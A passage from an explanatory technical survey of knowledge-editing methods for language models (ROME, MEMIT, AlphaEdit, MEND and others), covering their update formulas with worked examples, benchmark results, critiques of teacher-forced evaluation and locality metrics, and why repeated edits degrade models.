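Here o* is the new object, p is the edit prompt, and xⱼ is one of N random prefixes. P stands for the original model's probabilities, and P_z for its probabilities when z replaces the layer's output at the end of the subject's name. The first term falls as the new answer becomes more likely. The second, a KL divergence, penalizes any change in how the model continues p′, the phrase "[subject] is a". For aspirin, this penalty discourages values of z that would stop the model from describing aspirin as a drug.

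Finally, ROME writes the pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Ŵ is the new matrix, and the superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The required change r is v* − Wk*. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so C measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. Multiplying the column r by a row gives a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of r, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*.

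Among all the changes that would give this result, ROME picks the one that disturbs the sampled keys least, measured by the total squared change in their outputs. In the two-key example, suppose C = diag(10, 1), which means that the squared first entries of the sampled keys add up to 10 and the squared second entries add up to 1. The disturbance is then 10a² + b², in units of r squared, so a change to the first column costs ten times as much as the same change to the second. The calculation goes as follows:

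- C⁻¹k* = (0.8/10, 0.6/1) = (0.08, 0.6)
- (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.424
- a = 0.08/0.424 ≈ 0.19 and b = 0.6/0.424 ≈ 1.42

The old answer now moves by about 0.19r instead of 0.80r, and the total disturbance falls from 6.76 to 2.36. However, the weights change 1.43 times as much as in the plain update. A fact with the key (0, 1) would move by 1.42r, compared with 0.60r before. The ROME update can move it this far because little in the sample uses the second direction. Clinical facts that rarely appear on Wikipedia could be disturbed in the same way, because they would have little weight in C.

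### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

Knowledge graphs change by the thousand, and ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches under the name MEMIT. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main mathematical difference. ROME insists that the new key return the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the squared errors on new and old facts together, which allows a direct solution for a whole batch. For a single layer, the change is

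Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts. R = M₁ − W₀K₁ holds the required changes, where M₁ contains the new values and W₀ is the original matrix. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much weight the old facts get. Meng and colleagues typically set λ to 15,000.

For a single fact, this formula changes the columns in the same proportions as ROME but by a smaller amount. If C₀ = diag(10, 1) in the two-key example, the edited answer moves 30% of the way to its target and the old answer moves by 0.06r. If λ is a hundred times smaller, the edited answer moves 98% of the way and the old answer moves by 0.18r. A higher λ therefore changes old facts less but also makes the edit less complete.

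MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers, on the grounds that smaller changes to each are safer. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. The program first searches for a vector z that, as the model's internal state after layer 8, would produce the new answer. It then works upwards, and layer l tries to supply

(z − h) / (L − l + 1)

where L is 8 and h is the current state after layer 8. Layer 3 therefore tries to close a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all of the rest. The program recalculates the keys and the gap after each layer, because an edit to one layer changes what the layers above it receive. If an early layer falls short, later ones can make up some of the difference.

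By definition, a MEMIT batch cannot contain two edits with the same subject and relation but different objects. This suits a relation such as "capital", but not the many clinical relations that have several correct objects. For those, a developer would have to keep only one object or combine them into a single answer.

### AlphaEdit: avoiding the directions already in use

ROME and MEMIT penalize changes to old facts but still alter them slightly. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this entirely by restricting the edit to directions orthogonal to the preserved keys.

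The preserved keys form the columns of a matrix K₀, usually built from 100,000 Wikipedia triples. A program calculates K₀K₀ᵀ and breaks it down into eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to each other, and eigenvalues, which measure how heavily the keys use each direction. It collects the directions whose eigenvalue is zero as the columns of a matrix Û and computes

P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a vector by P removes everything except its part along those unused directions. Every preserved key becomes zero, so PK₀ = 0. If an edit adds ΔP to the weights instead of Δ, then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and the layer's output for every preserved key stays the same. The full update is

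Δ_AlphaEdit = R K₁ᵀ P (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

R and K₁ mean the same as in MEMIT. K_p contains the keys of facts from earlier edits, which the method is also designed to preserve. The identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large weight changes. Because P does not depend on the new facts, a developer can calculate it once and use it for every later edit.

In the two-key example, suppose (1, 0) is the only preserved key. P then deletes the first entry of any vector, and the edited key (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.6). The edit can use only the second column, so a = 0 and b = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. The old answer doesn't move at all:

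| Update | Added to first column | Added to second column | Change in old answer | Size of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain minimum-norm | 0.80r | 0.60r | 0.80r | 1.00 |
| Weighted by C, as in ROME | 0.19r | 1.42r | 0.19r | 1.43 |
| Old key projected out | 0 | 1.67r | 0 | 1.67 |

The last row leaves out the penalty I. With the penalty included, b falls to 0.44 and the edited answer moves only 26% of the way to its target. In a real model, this percentage depends on how large the keys are.

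Projection fully protects the facts on the list, but not others. A fact with the key (0, 1) moves by 1.67r, more than under either of the other updates. With the two directions weighted by C = diag(10, 1), the total disturbance is 2.78, compared with 2.36 for ROME.

### When keys are alike or fill the space

The overlap of 0.8 in the example is an arbitrary choice. With the same C and two keys of length one, a larger overlap has these effects:

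| Overlap between the keys | Old answer moves, plain update | Old answer moves, weighted by C | Weight change with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80r | 0.19r | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.95r | 0.51r | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.99r | 0.84r | 7.09 |

As the new and old keys grow more alike, weighting by C protects the old fact less and less. Projection still protects it, but the edit can use only the small part of the new key that differs from the old one, so the weight change grows without limit. If the keys are identical, projection makes the edit impossible. Because the key depends mainly on the subject, preserving other facts about aspirin could block an edit to the advice on aspirin.

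Similar subjects tend to have similar keys. Meng and colleagues therefore tested whether ROME's edits also affected neighbouring subjects, which they expected to be more vulnerable than random ones. Two drugs of the same class would probably be such neighbours.

Preserved keys can also use up all the directions available for an edit. In the two-key example, adding (0, 1) to the preserved list forces both a and b to be zero, which makes the edit impossible. A real layer has far fewer directions than the 100,000 preserved keys, so those keys could easily leave no direction unused. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, and they count a direction as free if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. Their proof that preserved outputs stay the same applies only to directions that are truly unused, so with this cut-off the output for a preserved fact can still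 change slightly. Every new edit also adds a key that later edits should avoid, and *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that both ROME and MEMIT disturbed other facts more and more as edits accumulated.

### MEND: a network that learns to edit

In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced MEND, which trains a small editor network to turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a better update.

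A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a gradient with 100 million entries, too many for a small network to take in. But for one example at one position in the text, this gradient is the product of a column δ and a row uᵀ. Here u is the input to the matrix, and δ measures how the loss depends on the matrix's output. The editor therefore needs only the 20,000 numbers in u and δ. It replaces them with altered versions, ũ and δ̃, and the new weights are

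W̃ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

where α is a step size that the editor also learns. In the two-key example, u is the edited key (0.8, 0.6), so an ordinary gradient step changes the columns in the same 0.8 to 0.6 proportion as the plain update. An editor that turned u into something close to (0, 1) would spare the old fact.

The editor learns this sort of adjustment from thousands of practice edits. Its training loss is

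c · (−ln p_new(y′ | x′)) + KL(p_old(· | x_loc) ‖ p_new(· | x_loc))

The first term tests whether the edited model gives the right answer y′ to x′, a rephrased version of the edit prompt. The second penalizes any change in its answers to x_loc, an unrelated question. The constant c, which Mitchell and colleagues set to 0.1, controls their relative weight.

Once trained, MEND's editor needs only one step per edit. In a test by the MEMIT team, MEND applied 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, while MEMIT took more than seven hours. However, MEND does not guarantee that a particular old fact stays the same, and the editor may do badly on edits unlike its training edits. Researchers still use MEND for comparison, including in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of models that interpret medical images as well as text.

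Other methods, such as GRACE and WISE, leave W unchanged and store edits in added components.

### The scores that made these methods known

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that they built from Wikidata facts. One example is that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. False statements make a harder test than true ones, because the model starts out strongly preferring another answer. Later teams used the same dataset:

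| Method | Model | Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Locality before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-J | 1 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 1 | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% | 83.0% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 83.5% |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 83.5% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 89.5% |
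| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 89.5% |

CounterFact defines these measures more leniently than usual. An edit counts as reliable if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, even if it would generate a different answer. Locality is the share of questions about similar subjects on which the true object is still more probable than the new one. A model that had lost all its knowledge could score about 50% on every measure, which is roughly what ROME scored after 10,000 edits.

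ROME still performed well on single edits. In GPT-J, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 99 percentage points on the edit prompt and 74 on rephrased prompts. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model described him as a physician and still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in his original field. MEND wrongly changed Millikan's field to medicine too. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with a constrained form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they rated it somewhat less fluent.

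Mitchell and colleagues reported their main results for MEND on other tasks. On T5-XXL, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, MEND's edit success (the average of reliability and generalization) was 89%, compared with 87% for plain fine-tuning. On a much smaller model, MEND's edit success fell from 98% with one edit to 67% with 125 edits at once.

AlphaEdit's advantage depended heavily on the model. Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and reported an average improvement of 36.7% over earlier methods. AlphaEdit's reliability was 33 points higher than MEMIT's on Llama 3 but only 1 point higher on GPT-J (99.8% against 98.6%), though its locality on GPT-J was 12 points higher. Editing with AlphaEdit also lowered Llama 3's locality by more than 21 points, despite the proof that preserved facts stay the same. This is probably because most of the test's neighbouring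 facts were not on the preserved list and their keys were close to the edited ones.

*Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveys later tests that found side effects the measures behind these scores had missed.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

ROME's early results seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds the right place to edit. Edits to GPT-2 XL generalized best around layer 18, in the middle range where average tracing effects were also strong. An average can hide large differences between facts, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the match holds for individual facts.

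They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced where the model stores each one. Many appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. They then used ROME to replace each fact at nine layers, and scored success as the rise in the new object's probability divided by the largest possible rise. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, success should be higher at layers with a strong tracing effect.

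At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

This result may be partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection when they measured generalization and locality, used GPT-2 XL, switched to another dataset, or replaced ROME with MEMIT or fine-tuning. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where location might be expected to matter more. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the task closely copied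 the tracing procedure, with noise on the subject's name and the original answer as the target. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, while editing only requires a place where changing the weights can change the answer. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others add. This explanation fits the ROME team's conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact, and their finding that no single feed-forward layer contributed much by itself.

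Causal tracing has helped researchers choose where to edit in general, but the evidence doesn't support tracing each new fact to decide where to edit it. Tracing drew attention to the feed-forward layers and to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better at that token on average than at others. Hase and colleagues accept both points, although they note that a test on individual facts would be stronger evidence for the choice of token. Averaged traces also supplied the default layer for GPT-J. Researchers often don't trace individual facts before editing them. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tested edits to models' moral judgements, ran ROME at the default layer of a standard software package without any tracing.

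Hase and colleagues worked with two models of at most 6 billion parameters and with short English prompts, so larger models might behave differently. But if their explanation is right, an edit can succeed without removing the old fact from the layers that held it, and a later change to the edited layer could bring the old fact back. Holmov and colleagues undid edits by blocking a few of the edited weights, which also suggests that the old fact can survive an edit.

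## Do single edits work as well as first reported?

Papers on editing methods often report that single edits succeed more than 95% of the time. When researchers question edited models in a more ordinary way, average success falls to about 39%, ranging from 69% for ROME on one model to 1% for GRACE on another. This is partly because the usual test helps the model with any answer longer than one word.

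### How teacher forcing hides an error

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. In normal use it decodes autoregressively, which means it continues from the tokens it has already generated. Teacher forcing is a test setup that gives the model the correct earlier tokens instead, even if it would have generated different ones.

Suppose an edit should make a model name John Russell Hind as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, but the edited model starts its answer with "James":

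| Word | Teacher forcing: model sees | Model predicts | Autoregressive: model sees | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | James | The question | James |
| 2 | … John | Russell | … James | Craig |
| 3 | … John Russell | Hind | … James Craig | Watson |

With teacher forcing, the model gets two of three words right and scores 67%, but a user would read "James Craig Watson", the name of a different astronomer.

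Small error rates also add up over several words. A model that gets each word right 90% of the time when given the correct earlier words has a teacher-forced score of 90%. If the errors are independent, it will produce a whole three-word answer correctly only 73% of the time (0.9³).

Teacher forcing can also mislead during training. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that a model may assign a high probability to a new fact just because its input includes the correct text before it. The training loss then understates how much the model still has to learn.

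### The QAEdit retest

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced QAEdit, a benchmark that measures how well edits correct a model's real mistakes. Its 19,249 questions come from three existing collections: 3,610 Google searches, 11,313 trivia questions and 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Only 771 are about health and medicine. The researchers tested each model on the questions it had originally got wrong (10,213 to 12,715 per model) and made each edit to a fresh copy of the model.

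They compared six methods: ROME, MEMIT, MEND, GRACE, WISE and FT-M. GRACE keeps a codebook of edits and applies an entry when a similar input arrives. WISE has a second memory for edited facts and a router that selects which memory to use. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning that trains only on the words of the new answer.

The usual test and the more realistic one differed in four ways:

| | Usual test | Realistic test |
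|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | The question after a short instruction |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Autoregressive decoding |
| End of the answer | At the length of the correct answer | Where the model stops |
| Scoring | Share of tokens that match | Another language model judges the answer |

The scores below are for reliability on QAEdit:

| Method | Usual test, range over models | Realistic, Llama 2 7B | Realistic, Mistral 7B | Realistic, Llama 3 8B |
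|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 56.2% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 84.5–98.7% | 58.5% | 55.5% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 85.0–96.7% | 55.2% | 56.3% | 64.9% |
| MEND | 90.3–94.2% | 33.3% | 54.4% | Not tested |
| WISE | 91.0–99.8% | 21.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% |
| GRACE | 98.3–99.9% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The average fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is for Llama 2 alone. ROME and MEMIT still corrected more than half of the mistakes, while GRACE, which had almost perfect scores on the usual test, corrected hardly any. Harder questions explain little of the drop, because the averages on two older benchmarks also fell from about 96%, to 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact. On rephrased QAEdit questions, ROME scored between 41% and 57%.

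### Which change lowers the scores?

Yang and colleagues also changed the parts of the test separately, using Llama 3 and 3,000 of the questions. Their results can be arranged so that each row adds one change to the row above:

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Add a short instruction | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Use autoregressive decoding | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
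| Have a model judge the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Let the edited model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

Changing the order would change how the drop is divided. ROME's final score is also 13 points below its score on the full set of questions, a gap too large to be chance, so the final scores are less certain than the pattern.

The methods fail for different reasons. ROME's score drops most at the last step. GRACE loses most of its score when an ordinary instruction such as "Please answer the question" is added to the prompt. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores of both GRACE and WISE mainly to false text that follows a correct answer. That explanation fits WISE, but GRACE's score was already close to zero before the test let the model generate text until it stopped on its own.

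### Wrong answers or failure to stop?

Some answers that fail the realistic test are correct at first. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and the judging model was instructed to mark repeated answers as incorrect. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* that the correct answers are usually shorter than five tokens, while the test often lets a model write up to 512. They argue that judging such long outputs introduces a bias.

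The objection is reasonable, but it can account for only part of the drop. ROME's true success rate in the step-by-step test would be 56% if all the extra text were harmful and about 78%, the score when the test cuts answers to the correct length, if all of it were harmless. The corresponding ranges are 53% to 70% for MEMIT and 11% to 48% for WISE. Even the upper figures are well below the original scores, and they are generous, because no user knows in advance how long the correct answer is. Some of the extra text is also plainly wrong. One edited model, asked the muddled question "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", replied that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

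Ordinary fine-tuning can also do well on the realistic test when it changes only a small part of the model and makes several passes over all the edits, instead of training on one edit at a time. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reported about 99% reliability for this method after 3,000 edits, on three models and three datasets. AlphaEdit scored between 2.7% and 94.3% in the same comparison. The fine-tuning method still scored only 12% to 76% on rephrased prompts, which test generalization.

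Newer papers have only partly adopted the stricter test. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports both autoregressive and teacher-forced results. *HoReN* (2026) uses autoregressive decoding but still cuts answers to the length of the correct one and counts matching tokens. The gap between the two kinds of test also appears in work on fine-tuning. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), a model scored 95.7% when ranking answers supplied by the test and 19.6% when writing the answer itself.

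### A thousand edits in a row

When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another, average reliability on the realistic test fell to about 9%. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and without it the average was only about 3%:

| Method | Usual test, range over models | Realistic test, range over models |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 92.5–97.3% | 22.9–53.1% |
| WISE | 52.6–80.2% | 6.0–19.5% |
| GRACE | 36.8–41.6% | 1.5–2.2% |
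| ROME | 3.4–11.4% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 0.0–5.8% | 0.0–0.2% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual test showed that ROME, MEMIT and MEND had collapsed, but it made WISE look usable. Editing one fact at a time also puts MEMIT at a disadvantage, because it is a batch method. It did best when it wrote all 1,000 edits at once, although no method tested in batches reached 30% on Llama 3. Later edits disrupt earlier ones and damage the rest of the model. After 1,000 edits, ROME's locality on the realistic test was below 3% on every model. GRACE's was 100%, but its edits had almost no effect.

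### Does the locality score detect damage?

After a single edit, ROME's locality on QAEdit was between 92% and 96% in the realistic test, which suggests that one edit does little harm. But many locality tests are flawed because they compare the edited model's answer with the dataset's answer instead of the model's own earlier answer. The original model may never have given the dataset's answer.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked how often this happens. They asked an unedited Llama 3 8B 2,000 of the ZsRE locality questions, and another model judged that only 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset. Even among these, Llama used the dataset's exact wording just 0.5% of the time, since a question with the answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" can also be answered with "MIT".

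Teacher-forced scores barely distinguished the questions the model could answer from those it could not. The model scored 40.6% under teacher forcing on questions where its own answer matched the dataset and 37.6% on the others. Once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", a model can predict "Institute of Technology" even if it could not otherwise identify where the person worked.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with its earlier self. At the end of each unrelated question, they look at the k tokens that the model considers most likely to come next, and calculate

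overlap = (number of tokens in the top k both before and after the edit) / k

If four of the top five tokens remain, the overlap is 80%. With k = 1, the score is the share of questions for which the most likely first token stays the same. They tested this measure by making 2,000 edits in one batch with MEMIT, and varying λ, MEMIT's weight on old facts:

| Llama 3 8B on ZsRE | Teacher-forced locality | Same top token |
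|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 38.5% | 100% |
| λ = 1,500,000 | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| λ = 15,000 (the usual setting) | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| λ = 150 | 42.9% | 29.4% |

The usual measure rose slightly after editing, as if the edits had improved the model's unrelated knowledge, but the new measure fell steadily as the protection weakened. At the usual setting, editing changed the most likely first token for more than half of the unrelated questions.

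The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between methods. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit had a higher teacher-forced locality score than MEMIT (45.3% against 43.3%), but it left the top token unchanged less often (32.6% against 46.0%). However, these edits were all made in one batch, and AlphaEdit's extra protection for earlier edits helps only when edits arrive in sequence. When Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods separately on ZsRE and CounterFact, the two rankings were nearly unrelated under the usual locality scores but almost identical under the top-token measure.

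The new measure may exaggerate the damage, because a model can change its first token and still give the same fact. An unedited model might begin with "The actor was Hugo Weaving", while an edited model that has learned to give short answers might begin with "Hugo". This could also explain why exact matches with the dataset rose from 0.2% to 5.2% after editing at the usual setting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first token leaves out much of what a model writes. A fuller test would compare complete answers and count cases of collateral corruption.

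### New answer, old choice

An edited model may write the new answer but still choose the old one when given both. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of three methods: AlphaEdit, RLEdit (which trains an editor network, as MEND does) and UltraEdit (which needs no such training). They asked each edited model to choose between its original answer and the new one. Some versions of the question also offered "uncertain" as an option.

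| Test | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, teacher forcing | 45.7% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| New answer, exact wording without teacher forcing | 18.1% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 58.5% |
| New answer chosen over the old one | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit's overall scores are about the same whether the model writes the answer or chooses it. The other two methods often made the model write the new answer, but they only slightly raised the rate of choosing it. (Gu and colleagues say that both fell below the unedited model, but the scores in their table are slightly above it.) With AlphaEdit, however, the model's results on general benchmarks declined as edits accumulated.

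The researchers next replaced the new answers with false ones and then edited the correct ones back in. After this third round, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the correct answer 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% after the first. This drop is worrying for medical facts, which may need correcting more than once.

Gu and colleagues conclude that a model can imitate an edit without replacing what it has stored. A multiple-choice test cannot establish that, because it too measures only the model's answers. The format is also noisy, since the unedited model chose the new answer a third of the time, even though the researchers had kept only questions on which it consistently gave its old answer. The results do show that success in one format does not guarantee success in another.

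In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested edits more directly in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They inserted 24 false facts, normally one at a time, and tested whether the model used each fact in practical tasks, defended it when challenged, and processed it internally as it did true statements. AlphaEdit often inserted one part of a fact without its consequences. Training on documents written by another model worked much better, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. But each fact took 40,000 such documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, so updating thousands of triples this way would be a great deal of work.

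### Which failures would matter to a user?

Repeating a correct answer is mostly a nuisance, and software can remove the repetition. A false sentence after a correct one is more serious because the user can't tell which to believe. GRACE's failure is also serious because a doctor who words a question differently may get the outdated advice with no sign that anyone has corrected it.

Surface compliance would matter whenever a user asks the model to choose between old and new information. For example, a doctor may well ask whether a 65-year-old should start daily aspirin or avoid it. Teacher-forced scores are weak evidence of how an edited model would answer.

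Edited models can also give wrong answers when a prompt contains "not". In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited facts such as a person's native language, then asked models to complete both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the same sentence with "is not". On CounterFact, Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of the ordinary prompts, but also to 73.1% of the negated ones, where it was wrong. On another dataset, the figure for negated prompts was only 4.2%. Unedited models may also handle "not" badly, and a comparison with them would show how much of the error comes from editing. In a clinic, a model making this mistake would name the newly recommended drug when a doctor asks which one a patient should not take.

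## Why do repeated edits damage the whole model?

An edit changes a matrix that the model uses for every input. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit limit the effect on other inputs but don't remove it, and each new edit acts on weights that earlier edits have shifted. After enough edits, the side effects reach facts and skills unrelated to the edits. With the older methods, the model can eventually lose the ability to write real words.

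### Gradual decline, then sudden collapse

Three studies from 2024 found that editing facts can damage a model's other abilities. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Akshat Gupta and colleagues) reported that models edited one fact at a time with ROME and MEMIT gradually lost earlier edits and other skills, then lost almost everything at once. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Wanli Yang and colleagues) found that a few edits, and sometimes just one, could ruin a model. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jia-Chen Gu and colleagues) found that edited models became worse at reasoning and answering questions. It proposed RECT, a remedy that limits how much an edit changes the weights.

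Those studies used models that are now old, but the same pattern appears in later tests. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited Llama-3.1-8B one fact at a time, using the ZsRE questions. The model generated its answers normally, without teacher forcing, and another model judged them. Reliability changed as follows:

| Edits so far | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
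|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 83% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Whole dataset | 0% | 0% | 69% |

With MEND, performance fell to zero within ten edits. With MEMIT, it had declined only slightly after 500 edits, so a developer who tested the model then would have had little warning of the later collapse. Performance with ROME and MEMIT also ended close to zero in the 1,000-edit test on QAEdit.

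### Small changes in quiet directions

Ren and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a layer's output varies across inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, that output is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and it varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others.

To find these directions, they collect the outputs for n inputs, subtract the average, and apply singular value decomposition. This standard calculation gives a set of directions at right angles to each other and a singular value σ_k for each one. The typical size of the signal in direction k is σ_k/√n. If an edit shifts the output by c_k in that direction, the shift relative to the usual signal is

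R_k = √n · |c_k| / σ_k

An R_k of 1 means that the shift is as large as the signal normally is. Suppose there are 100 inputs, so √n is 10, and an edit shifts the output by 0.1 in each of two directions:

| | Strong direction | Quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value σ_k | 50 | 0.5 |
| Typical signal | 5 | 0.05 |
| Shift from the edit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R_k | 0.02 | 2 |

The same shift is 2% of the usual signal in one direction but twice the usual signal in the other. The contrast is far greater in real models. Measured on 100,000 pieces of web text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B had a largest singular value of about 303 and a smallest of 0.0000076. In the direction with the smallest singular value, a shift of one millionth would be about 40 times the usual signal.

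Repeated edits can make this worse. If every edit pushed the output the same way, R_k would grow in proportion to the number of edits, which Ren and colleagues present as the worst case. For the strong direction in the example, R_k would rise from 0.02 after one edit to 20 after 1,000. If the pushes were equally likely to go either way, they would mostly cancel out, and R_k would typically reach only about 0.6.

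Their argument makes three assumptions:

- The output varies much less in some directions than in others, which they call dimensional collapse.
- A single edit is small enough that its effect on the output is roughly proportional to the change in the weights.
- The directions themselves stay the same while edits accumulate.

The first assumption holds in that the largest and smallest singular values are very far apart. But "collapse" is a strong word, since the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the outputs use, was 3,099 out of 4,096 in layer 10 and 1,023 in the last layer. The third assumption fails during a long series of edits. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that drifting directions make the real damage worse than their formula predicts.

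The theory also doesn't show that a large R_k leads to a wrong answer. A value near zero is still small after a fortyfold increase, and it may not affect later layers. Ren and colleagues don't claim that quiet directions carry meaning, and they describe their theory as a hypothesis that further tests could disprove.

### Does the ratio predict the damage?

Ren and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the typical value of the ratio R_k and the model's scores at different points in a series of edits. A correlation of −1 would mean that the scores always fell as R_k rose.

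| Method | Reliability | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| WISE | −0.77 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The correlations are strong for ROME and MEMIT, but none for AlphaEdit is statistically distinguishable from zero. The ROME and MEMIT correlations are still weak evidence of a cause, because they appear to rest on only nine checkpoints per method, and anything that grows with the number of edits would correlate with a falling score.

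The measurements after a single edit raise further doubts. In most of the layers tested, R_k was above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions for both ROME and AlphaEdit. Since one edit usually does little harm, an R_k above 1 cannot by itself mean serious damage. The average shift at layer 15 was also the same (2.64) for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, although the three methods change the weights differently.

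Ren and colleagues also measured how closely the layer's 2,000 strongest directions matched the original ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With AlphaEdit, the match was 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four. The second edit is unlikely to have repaired the damage from the first, so some of these figures may reflect the measuring procedure, such as a change in the sampled text, rather than the edits.

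For the ten strongest directions, the match with ROME was 0.97 after ten edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, and reliability collapsed over the same period. With AlphaEdit, the match was still 0.96 at the end. ROME's accumulated changes may have grown large enough to overwhelm the layer's main signal, which would explain the collapse without any role for quiet directions.

### Why AlphaEdit lasts longer

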